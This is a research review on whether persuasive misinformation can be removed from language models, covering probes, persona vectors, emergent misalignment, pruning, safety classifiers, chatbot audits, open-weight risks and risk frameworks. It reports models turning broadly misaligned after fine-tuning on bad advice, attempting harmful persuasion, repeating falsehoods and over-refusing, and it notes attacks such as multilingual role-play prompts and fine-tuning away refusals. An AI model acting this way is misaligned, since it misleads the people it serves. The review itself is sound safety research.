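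A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether a text has some property. Training a probe doesn't change the model. Steering, which Li and colleagues used against toxicity, changes what the model writes by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting one.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information. It doesn't show that the model uses that information when it writes, or that removing it would eliminate the ability to persuade or deceive while leaving other abilities intact. Steering is better evidence because it changes the output, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the ability can be removed from them.

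### Probes for persuasion

In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained probes on the activations of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters to detect whether a persuader had succeeded, what personality the listener had, and whether the persuader was appealing to logic, emotion or credibility. The model read training conversations written by GPT-4o, about 100 for each category.

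The researchers tested the probes on conversations between language models and on conversations in which one person asked another to give to charity. In the model conversations, the success probe perfectly separated persuaded listeners from unpersuaded ones at the second-to-last turn. In the human conversations, which averaged 20 turns, it did best between turns 8 and 12, when people usually said whether they would donate, and worse once they began saying goodbye. In one conversation where the listener had refused, the probe's estimate of success rose at "Have a nice day!", so it was probably detecting friendliness as well as persuasion.

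The other probes are harder to judge. No method was consistently best at estimating personality. GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which appeal a persuader was using (agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The researchers therefore compared the appeal probe with another language model's judgements, and the probe matched those judgements better than Llama's own answers did.

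Llama didn't write any of these conversations. The probes show that a model can recognise signs of persuasion in other people's words, which is a different task from persuading someone. The main experiments also didn't steer the model or remove anything from it, so they can't show whether persuasive writing depends on the patterns the probes found.

### Persona vectors

Steering can target a trait of character as well as a topic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method called persona vectors, which starts from a plain description of a trait. An automatic procedure collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

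v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

steered activation = original activation + αv

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors included a vector for a model's tendency to fabricate. Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens this tendency, and subtracting the vector suppresses it. Developers can also use the vector to monitor a model without steering it. Fabrication is relevant here because invented evidence helped GPT-4o promote conspiracy theories. Suppressing it would help less with a leaflet whose only false claim comes from the user, or with true facts arranged to mislead.

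Steering too strongly can damage a model's other abilities, as it did in the toxicity experiments. Persona vectors are also subtracted while the model is running, so anyone with a copy of an open-weight model could leave that step out.

### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Some of the best evidence about a model's readiness to mislead comes from an unexpected side effect of fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested whether training on ordinary bad advice would have the same effect.

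The researchers had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested it with 44 prompts on a variety of subjects. The copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, showing malicious intent or promoting illegal or unethical acts, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

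Wang and colleagues also describe work by Turner and colleagues, who found the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Some models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and sports gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively, on questions outside the subject they had trained on.

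Wang and colleagues looked for what the training had changed using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into simpler patterns called features. They compared about 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, then steered the model with the most promising ones. The feature with the strongest effect, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several other features involved sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed the behaviour. The researchers limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

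In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception and manipulation, among others, in four open-weight models. Steering single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

A small amount of further training also reversed the change. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, at the end of training, the copy corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the copy corrected with secure code.

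Training a model on bad car advice changed its answers about money, and training on good health advice corrected a model trained on insecure code. Neither would happen if a model's readiness to mislead were a set of facts about each subject. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the characters likely to give them. They got similar results from reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer. A score carries so little information that the model probably already had the disposition to mislead.

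This disposition is a propensity rather than a skill. GPT-4o could presumably already describe a bank robbery, and training on 120 examples of good code is unlikely to have removed that ability. As with the honesty scores in the MASK benchmark, a small amount of later training changed what the model tended to say. Wang and colleagues' misalignment score measured malice and illegality, not whether anyone would believe the answers, so a model that tells people to rob a bank may still be very poor at writing propaganda. A model with no malicious disposition can also write a false leaflet because it follows instructions.

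No single feature controls the disposition either. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire feature did increase factual errors.

Filtering out the source of these features would mean removing a good deal of fiction. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated the features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

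### How models store facts and skills

Persuasion might still be removable if models store skills separately from facts. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at Goodfire, a company that studies model internals, investigated whether models do this. They measured curvature, which is how sharply a model's errors increase when its parameters change slightly in a given direction.

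A memorised passage depends heavily on a few directions, but different passages depend on different ones. Averaged over a large amount of text, each of these directions therefore seems unimportant. Directions that many texts use keep a high average. The researchers split each parameter matrix into components and estimated each one's average curvature:

curvature of component (i, j) ≈ λᵢ × μⱼ

Here μ measures how strongly the data activates an input direction, and λ measures how strongly the error responds to an output direction. The researchers edited two of the matrices in three layers of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. They kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total curvature, and removed the rest.

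| Task | Performance after the edit, as a share of the original |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Facts and reasoning therefore seem to depend on partly different components. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on questions about who runs a company, but hardly changed on some common facts. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation for memorised text. Small deletions removed that text with little effect on other text, but larger deletions damaged both.

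Arithmetic is a skill, yet it seems to depend on components with few other uses. In one problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Persuasive writing could also depend on some components like these, so it might be removable even though it is a skill.

Merullo and colleagues did not test persuasive writing. Writing the water meter leaflet is most like answering from a supplied text, because the user provides the claim, so the edit would probably leave most of the model's ability to write it intact. The edit might do more damage to the model's performance in a long political conversation, which draws on many recalled facts, whether or not the model was persuading honestly.

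The location of an ability may also change. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) starts from earlier evidence that a single direction can separate reasoning from factual recall, and examines whether that direction stays the same after further training. If it changes, a safeguard built around the old direction could stop working after fine-tuning.

### Pruning harmful answers

Pruning, which sets chosen parameters to zero, is a more direct test of whether an ability can be removed. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used it to look for the parameters that help a model answer harmful requests. They collected 412 harmful requests with answers from a version of the model that no longer refused, and 412 ordinary instructions with answers. They then estimated how much each parameter contributed to the harmful answers:

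importance = parameter × gradient of the error on the answer

The gradient measures how the error changes when the parameter changes. If a parameter's importance is negative, deleting it should make the harmful answer less likely. The researchers ranked parameters separately for harmful and ordinary answers, then pruned those that ranked high for harmful answers but not for ordinary ones.

They pruned only about 0.0005–0.001% of each model's parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The table shows how harmful the models' answers were under three attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1, before and after pruning.

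| Attack | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 14 billion | Qwen, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless instructions | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| 256 examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Requests in ten languages with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |

Pruning the parameters identified using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced other kinds, such as hate speech. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were harmful, whereas filtering toxic text out of the training data had made models worse at recognising it. Most scores on general tests dropped little, and instruction following dropped the most. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions about money.

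The effect went beyond refusal. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled the models' ability to refuse, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. But fine-tuning on just 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, though some looked right but lacked useful detail. The pruning had therefore left intact most of what the models needed to produce such answers.

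The separation seems to come from safety training. It was much weaker in models that had only been pretrained. In OLMo models saved at successive stages of training, harmful answers became separable from refusal only once the developers trained the model to prefer safe answers to unsafe ones. Orgad and colleagues think this training concentrates harmful answering in fewer parameters. If so, pruning may work best on requests that models have learned to refuse. A request for a leaflet about water meters may not seem harmful, especially if the user doesn't mention that the leaflet's claim is false.

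The same method also reduced emergent misalignment. Pruning a model before training it on bad advice made the misbehaviour less likely to spread to other subjects, although the model still learned to give the bad advice. Pruning the parameters for harmful requests didn't stop the spread, so different parameters were involved. Readiness to obey a harmful request therefore seems at least partly separate from a general tendency to misbehave.

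Orgad and colleagues could not separate factual knowledge from other abilities in this way. The Goodfire edit did not separate them cleanly either. It removed only part of the model's factual recall and also damaged its arithmetic, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

### Would pruning work on persuasive writing?

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of research on deceptive AI, claims that deception can't be removed from an advanced model without damaging its core intelligence, because deceiving requires general abilities such as understanding its surroundings, planning and acting. But the survey defines deception as misleading others in ways that benefit the system, which doesn't obviously cover a misleading leaflet written at a user's request. The pruning results also show that developers can greatly reduce some harmful behaviour with limited damage to a model's other abilities,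 even if a little training brings the behaviour back.

None of these experiments measured whether a model had become worse at writing persuasive falsehoods. The main pruning tests covered adult content, hate speech, malware, physical harm and privacy violations, but not misinformation. They scored whether the model complied and gave specific, relevant information, not whether a reader would believe the answer. The general tests didn't include honest persuasion, so a loss of that ability could have gone unnoticed.

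Orgad and colleagues' method could be adapted to test whether persuasive misinformation depends on its own set of parameters. Researchers would rank a model's parameters once using persuasive false leaflets and once using equally persuasive true ones, then prune the parameters that mattered only for the false leaflets. If both kinds of leaflet depend on the same parameters, there would be almost nothing to prune. Using ordinary instructions instead of true leaflets would probably identify more parameters to prune, but these might include some that the model needs to explain why a vaccine is safe.

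## What can safeguards aimed at content do, and what must be done by other means?

Safeguards aimed at content, such as a filter that removes text about dangerous viruses or a rule that makes a model refuse questions about nerve agents, need a boundary between what is forbidden and what is allowed. In biology, developers can draw a rough boundary by subject, because few people need the forbidden material. Misinformation can be about any subject, so developers have to draw the boundary some other way.

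A safeguard aimed at content can't tell from a text's wording alone whether its claims are true. For *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), Khan, Dogan and colleagues turned claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false into 440 requests for articles. They replaced many of the names with blanks so that they could test the same requests on other countries. One request is for an article about two cases of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in whichever country fills the blank. Whether that article is misinformation depends on how many cases the country has, which can change overnight.

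Knowing that a claim is false also isn't enough to identify misuse. A novelist, a satirist, a teacher preparing a lesson on rumours and a company training a classifier could all ask for the leaflet about water meters, and so could someone who wants to frighten the town. They might all receive the same text and differ only in how they use it afterwards, which the model has no information about.

Both limits that Roger describes in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* apply to the leaflet. Removing information can't stop a model from putting permitted knowledge to a harmful use, or from using information in the prompt. Roger expects the second problem to grow as models improve. He writes that probably nothing can help with the first, because it is so hard to know what a user intends.

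That seems right for a single request, which reveals very little, but too pessimistic for a series. Someone who asks for 500 complaints about water meters, each in the voice of a different resident, reveals a good deal more than someone who asks for one leaflet.

A safeguard with an imprecise boundary can also be useful. Email providers block most spam without defining it exactly. The table shows what four content measures can address, and why each would probably miss the leaflet.

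| Measure | What it can reach | Why it would probably miss the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning known false claims | Stories that someone has already noticed | The user supplies the claim |
| Refusing certain topics | Requests about listed subjects, such as vaccines | Water meters are not on the list |
| Classifying requests or answers | Text that resembles the classifier's training examples | It resembles an ordinary public health leaflet |
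| Matching claims against fact-checks | Claims that fact-checkers have examined | Nobody has checked a new rumour about one town |

### Refusals and classifiers

*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) reports that the leading companies' policies uniformly prohibit harmful persuasion and factual inaccuracy, yet their models often attempted harmful persuasion when simply asked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, tried to convince a user that the chemtrail conspiracy theory was true. Refusal training can do better, as when GPT-5.2 argued against most of the conspiracy theories it was told to promote.

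Khan and colleagues found that compliance varied widely between languages. They sent their 440 original requests to GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 in eight languages, and a native speaker of each language checked whether the model had written the article. Llama complied with 69% of the English requests about Nigeria and all of the Nepali ones. GPT-4o complied with 77% of the English requests about Cameroon and all of the Urdu ones. Someone whose request fails in English could therefore ask in another language and translate the result.

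Both models are well behind the current leaders, and newer ones may refuse more. The figures also count articles written, not readers convinced.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 open-weight models and found that cautious models blocked more unsafe output but also refused more harmless requests, while permissive models did the reverse. The models often refused harmless requests that mentioned prominent racial or religious groups, yet consistently failed to block attacks on disabled people. If refusals of misinformation followed the same pattern, a model might refuse to answer an honest question about vaccine side effects but still write the leaflet about water meters.

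A separate classifier can check requests before they reach the model. Khan and colleagues filled the blanks with names from 195 countries to make about 670,000 requests, then tested three generations of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, on them. The table shows the share each version marked as unsafe.

| Language of the request | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
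| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Farsi | 0.2% | 4.7% | 31.9% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

Khan and colleagues attribute the jump in the third version mainly to a new defamation category. This category probably helped the classifier recognise accusations against particular people, which are only one kind of misinformation. Their example is a request for an article about how full-time jobs fell throughout Joe Biden's presidency. The claim is misleading, but it defames nobody and fits none of the classifier's other categories.

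A classifier would need the employment figures to catch a false claim about jobs. A category for "claims about jobs" would also block accurate articles about unemployment. The test used requests built from false claims, so it doesn't show how many requests for true articles Llama Guard 3 would have blocked. Some of the claims in the filled-in requests may have been true, such as the one about Marburg virus in a country that had an outbreak.

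Classifiers can also check finished text. *Breaking Bad*, a study of false COVID-19 posts written with Gab AI, a lightly moderated chatbot, found that language models consistently failed to recognise the posts as misinformation when given no examples. They did much better with carefully chosen examples and step-by-step reasoning. This method is useful against a rumour that is already circulating, but less useful against a new one.

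### How often chatbots repeat known falsehoods

Safeguards should work best on claims that fact-checkers have already examined. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, regularly tests leading chatbots on such claims. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), it takes them from its own catalogue of provably false stories. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) reports that NewsGuard chooses ten claims and tests each using a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious request designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

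NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot answers repeating a falsehood rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard connects the two changes, explaining that the chatbots had gained web search and stopped declining questions, but often treated unreliable sites as credible.

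| Audit | Repeated the falsehood | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The debunking rates of 51% and 65% come from subtracting the other two columns from 100%. They make the year look less bad than the headline does, because chatbots debunked more falsehoods in August 2025 than a year earlier, though they also repeated more. Which change matters more depends on the user. Someone who might have looked elsewhere after getting no answer may stop looking after getting a false one.

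The monthly results also vary too much to show a clear trend. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the source of the July figures, gives a combined rate of 25% for false answers and non-answers that month, down from 40% in June. The models are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, but the news changed, and some false stories are harder to recognise than others.

Asking about ten claims in three ways yields only 30 answers per chatbot. The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information* gives the August 2025 rates for individual chatbots, from 10% (three answers) for Claude to 56.67% (17 answers) for Inflection's Pi. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

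Chatbots again did worse in other languages. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025), an audit in seven languages, found that chatbots gave a false answer or no answer more than half the time in Russian and Chinese.

Chatbots did better in a later test. For its report *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR wrote 30 questions with NewsGuard about false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot rejected the premise of that question, and on average they debunked about three-quarters of the stories. They were also less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to leave a falsehood entirely unchallenged.

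The AI summaries above search results did worse, debunking most of the stories but leaving more unchallenged than the ordinary links did. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative, and that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. NPR asked only in English, and its questions tested whether a chatbot would mislead someone asking about a story. NewsGuard's malicious prompts come closer to testing whether a chatbot would help someone spread a false story, but NewsGuard's overall rates combine the results from those prompts with results from innocent questions.

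Companies' fixes for known falsehoods can be narrow. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had failed, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them. Blocking a source can also fail to block its claims. The Decoder reports that in March 2025 Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, but then began citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK.

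Checking a request against reliable documents is more flexible than blocking sources or stories one at a time. Khan and colleagues found that models wrote up to 53% less misinformation with this check. It worked less well in some languages and regions because good information was scarcer there. It also can't check an entirely new claim, because no reliable document covers it yet.

### Training a model to write less propaganda

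Developers could target the style of propaganda instead of its claims. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) trained one classifier to recognise propaganda and others to find techniques such as loaded language, name-calling and appeals to fear. They then took the main claims of 1,000 news articles, some from propaganda sites and some not, and asked three models to write propaganda for those claims. The first classifier labelled 99% of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77% of those by Llama 3.1.

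Instructing GPT-4o to be factual and not to produce propaganda had almost no effect. When the researchers then asked it for propaganda, the classifier still flagged 99% of the articles. A similar instruction worked better in the conspiracy experiments, where telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its effect on belief by more than half. But in those experiments, nothing else in the prompt told the model to break the rule.

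The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on pairs of articles about the same claim, one propagandistic and one neutral. They tried three methods and tested each on 250 new claims.

| Training | Articles classified as propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 24.1 |
| Learning to prefer the neutral article (DPO) | 28% | 5.3 |
| Imitating the neutral article (SFT) | 14% | 5.7 |
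| Imitation and preference combined (ORPO) | 10% | 1.8 |

Two people checked 50 articles from the model trained with the combined method. One judged that 49 were not propaganda, and the other judged that none were. The classifier had flagged 14.4% of the articles that the original Llama wrote when asked for neutral ones, so the retrained model seems to have responded to requests for propaganda with more or less ordinary articles.

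The training greatly reduced Llama's propensity to write propaganda, but this is much weaker evidence that it reduced the model's ability to do so. The training left Llama's original parameters unchanged and adjusted only a small set of added ones, so what the model had learned about writing propaganda was still there. The main experiments did not test whether retraining could bring the behaviour back, so the method's resistance to tampering is unknown.

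No readers rated whether the new articles were less convincing, either. An article can argue for a false claim in a calm tone and pass as neutral. The British experiments on political persuasion also found that telling a model to use facts and evidence worked better than telling it to appeal to moral values, so the training might remove the style that readers find easiest to distrust.

The classifiers' mistakes suggest how the training could make a model's journalism worse. The name-calling classifier sometimes flagged quoted insults, as in a report that football fans had called a goalkeeper "useless". Another classifier flagged a sentence about sugar prices "languishing". A model trained to avoid everything these classifiers catch might write duller news stories, or less accurate ones if it stopped quoting people. The main results cover only requests for propaganda, so they don't show whether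 this happened.

### Watching accounts and limiting distribution

Other measures act on what people do with a model. A company that runs its own chatbot can look for patterns across an account's requests, suspend the account and share what it finds with social media platforms. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 fake social media accounts for political clients. Its operators used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should like, share or comment on real people's posts. Many of those requests may have looked like ordinary marketing on their own, but together they showed a network of fake accounts.

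OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, though these included scams and hacking as well as covert propaganda. Such reports cover only the operations a company catches, so they can't show what share escapes. A suspended customer can also open another account or switch to another model.

Companies also have trouble judging users' intentions through monitoring, since a political consultant and a propagandist may make much the same requests. One commenter on Roger's post points out that many AI companies nevertheless rely mainly on monitoring and refusals, and calls this far from bulletproof. Closer monitoring would catch more propagandists, but companies would have to examine more of their honest customers' private requests.

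Provenance measures record where a piece of content came from. They can help show that a photograph came from a news agency, but text easily loses its label when someone copies it. A "written by AI" label also doesn't show that the text is false, and people write plenty of propaganda themselves.

Social media platforms can limit how often new accounts post, slow the forwarding of messages, or remove groups of accounts that pretend to be unconnected. They can do this without knowing who or what wrote a post, and without judging whether, for example, water meters cause headaches. These measures still need limits, because real residents also organise campaigns and post similar messages. But it is often easier to show that an account's identity is false than to show that its claims are.

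Corrections come later still. They worked well in the conspiracy experiments, where participants received one immediately after the misleading conversation. Outside a laboratory, a chatbot can partly serve the same purpose by debunking a rumour when a user asks about it. Mike Caulfield, a specialist in digital literacy, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. Chatbots can help in this way only when people doubt what they have read or are curious enough to ask.

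### Is text or reach the bottleneck?

Whether any of these measures is worth its drawbacks depends on how much harm language models add. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call this marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do with existing technology, given existing defences. If a propagandist could hire a writer just as easily, stopping the model from writing misinformation would achieve little.

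Simon, Altay and Mercier made a similar case in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that producing more misinformation does not necessarily lead people to read more of it, because attention is limited and a small group of willing readers accounts for much of the demand. Better writing would add little, since existing falsehoods already satisfy those readers. They also doubted that personalised messages would make much difference. On this view, readers are scarcer than misinformation, so safeguards should concentrate on distribution.

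Several later findings support them. DC Weekly more than doubled its output with a language model, but its articles did not become more persuasive. In the large British experiments, models became only slightly more persuasive when given personal information about participants. Anthropic reported that none of the content from the network of fake accounts went viral.

The main reply is that models have removed a limit on persuasive conversation. Propagandists could always copy leaflets cheaply, but each conversation used to occupy a person for its whole length. In the 2026 experiments, models also changed opinions more than elite debaters did. However, the experimenters paid people to stay and talk, whereas a propagandist has to find people who will do so unpaid. The companies behind popular chatbots already have such an audience, so a hidden bias in one of their models could matter much more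 than an outsider's bot.

Scale can also wear down the people who check claims. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had seven recent models write false or misleading articles on 60 topics, using seven kinds of prompt and two tasks, which made 5,880 attempts. Another model rated the articles from 1 to 5 on five scales: how checkable the claims looked, how much harm they could do, how credible the sources seemed, how closely the article resembled real journalism, and how much work it would take to verify. The researchers converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1 and combined them:

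VEX score = share of attempts that succeeded × share not refused × average of the five ratings

A high score means that a model readily writes articles that a fact-checker would feel obliged to check but would struggle to confirm or refute. Checking such articles with AI agents cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing them. Some of the articles cited real government agencies for claims that the AI agents could not verify without consulting an expert or seeing unpublished data.

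The wide range makes it hard to say how serious the imbalance is. At 3 times the cost, a well-funded newsroom could probably keep up, but at 169 times it would have to ignore nearly everything. Fact-checkers already ignore most false articles because hardly anyone reads them, so the amount of checking needed still depends on how many people the articles reach. The ratings also came from a model, and nobody sent the articles to a working newsroom.

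Perhaps the most important development since 2023 is that propagandists can now write for machines. According to The Decoder, the Pravda network floods the internet with material for AI systems to pick up. In August 2025, six of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested repeated as fact a Russian operation's invented story that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. A site with few human readers may reach many people through chatbots, so publishing more text can widen its audience.

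It is less clear how often this happens. NPR found that, for the most part, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as ordinary search results did. The Moldovan story was one example, and NewsGuard presumably chose it because it was a good test. Chatbot companies can also respond by choosing better sources, which limits distribution rather than what their models can write.

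### Models that anyone can download

Most of these measures assume that a company controls the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why this assumption fails for open-weight models. Users can switch off any filter that runs alongside the model and fine-tune away its refusals. People have modified thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and nobody can monitor all the copies.

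A developer also cannot recall a model once its weights are public. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be built into its parameters. Casper and colleagues, like O'Brien and colleagues, think filtering the training data keeps out scientific knowledge more durably than it keeps out propensities. They leave open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely mixed with useful ones, and writing persuasive misinformation appears to be such an ability.

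Such a safeguard may already be too late to achieve much for single messages. Qwen1.5-7B, which anyone could download in 2024, was about as persuasive as the best commercial models of the time. Even if every later developer found a way to remove the ability, propagandists could keep using the old model. In long conversations, larger models still had an advantage. But Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the leading ones, so that advantage will probably delay propagandists only briefly.

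One suggestion is that developers release models in stages, starting with limited access, to discover unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. This could reveal a new kind of influence operation before a full release. After that release, the remaining measures are mostly those that don't depend on the model: finding fake accounts, limiting distribution and correcting false claims.

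### The same tools in a censor's hands

If developers found a reliable way to remove a viewpoint from a model, others could use it too. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, argue that this is already happening. They describe the stages at which a developer can shape a model. Filtering the training data takes the most money and expertise but changes the model most deeply. Post-training costs less and is easier to undo. Hidden instructions and output classifiers are the easiest to change and the most superficial.

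The main examples come from China, where the rules require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values". The regulator reportedly makes companies test their models on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and prepare another 5,000 to 10,000 that the models must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists saw one Chinese model, Yi-large, finish an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. A private owner can also influence a model's political answers. Changes to the instructions for Elon Musk's Grok seem to have moved its answers towards his views.

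Censorship can also affect models outside the censor's control. Ball and Hackemann cite evidence that Western models avoid some subjects when users write in Simplified Chinese, because so much of the available text has passed through the Chinese government's controls.

Ball and Hackemann also give arguments against their own view. Governments can ban foreign models, as China does, so they hardly need these techniques. In democracies, courts and laws limit what officials can demand. Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop, and they recommend outside audits, tests for suppressed information and competition between models. Competition may be the most useful of these, since an audit helps little if users have no other model to switch to.

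The danger of political misuse seems greater for misinformation than for biology. A filter for virus research gives a government little control over public debate, but a safeguard against false claims requires someone to decide which claims are false. The unlearning procedure that made Gemma less likely to blame NATO for the war in Ukraine needed only a set of unwanted answers, and it would have run the same way on answers blaming Russia.

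A censor also has an easier task than a safety researcher, because the censor can forbid a whole subject and accept the damage. The researcher wants a model that won't write a false leaflet about water meters but can still explain, debunk and argue, and there may be no clear boundary between these abilities. Measures aimed at use don't entirely avoid the problem of helping censors, since monitoring that finds a network of fake accounts can also find a dissident.

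## How do risk frameworks treat an ability that cannot be cut out?

Several AI companies have published frameworks that tie their safeguards to what their models can do. Most set capability thresholds, and when a model's measured ability reaches one, the company has to add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

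In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have effective safeguards before releasing it. A model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development too, and has committed to halting development until it has specified them.

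OpenAI runs automated tests on versions of a model that almost never refuse, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. An internal group reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, who decide. In August 2026, after testing a forthcoming model called Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber ability, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

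A company could set a risk threshold for persuasion even if it can't separate persuasion from good writing, because a threshold doesn't require removing the ability. OpenAI notes that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability, and its possible safeguards include refusals, monitoring and giving access only to trusted users. The harder problems are choosing the level of the threshold and finding a safeguard that doesn't take a useful ability away from everyone.

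### Where to draw the line

OpenAI's biology threshold is a recognisable point at which a novice can make a known weapon with the model's help. Persuasion has no obvious equivalent. In the large British experiments, persuasiveness rose gradually with model size, with no sudden jump at which a model became dangerous.

Across those experiments, models moved opinion by 8.34 points with a basic prompt and 10.60 points when told to focus on facts and evidence. If a company set its limit at 10 points, that one instruction would push a typical model over it.

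Models have already reached human performance, which might seem a more natural limit. Raman and colleagues cite OpenAI's early 2025 report that its o3-mini model wrote arguments about as persuasive as people's. They suggest setting thresholds for open-weight models well below the level of human experts, perhaps halfway, though they mainly had weapons knowledge in mind. For political messages, a limit that low would probably have ruled out Qwen1.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

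Restricting access is also harder. A company could limit detailed help with virology to approved laboratories without most users noticing, but restricting help with clear argument in the same way would be impractical because so many ordinary users rely on it.

### Limits based on harm

Raman and colleagues deal with this by changing what the threshold measures. For chemical and biological weapons, they would set the threshold where a model is substantially more useful than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. For misinformation, they would set it where a model's output causes immediate, severe harm that rapid spread could make worse. Their example is false information about vaccines during a pandemic, which can harm the people who believe it, those they infect and the wider economy.

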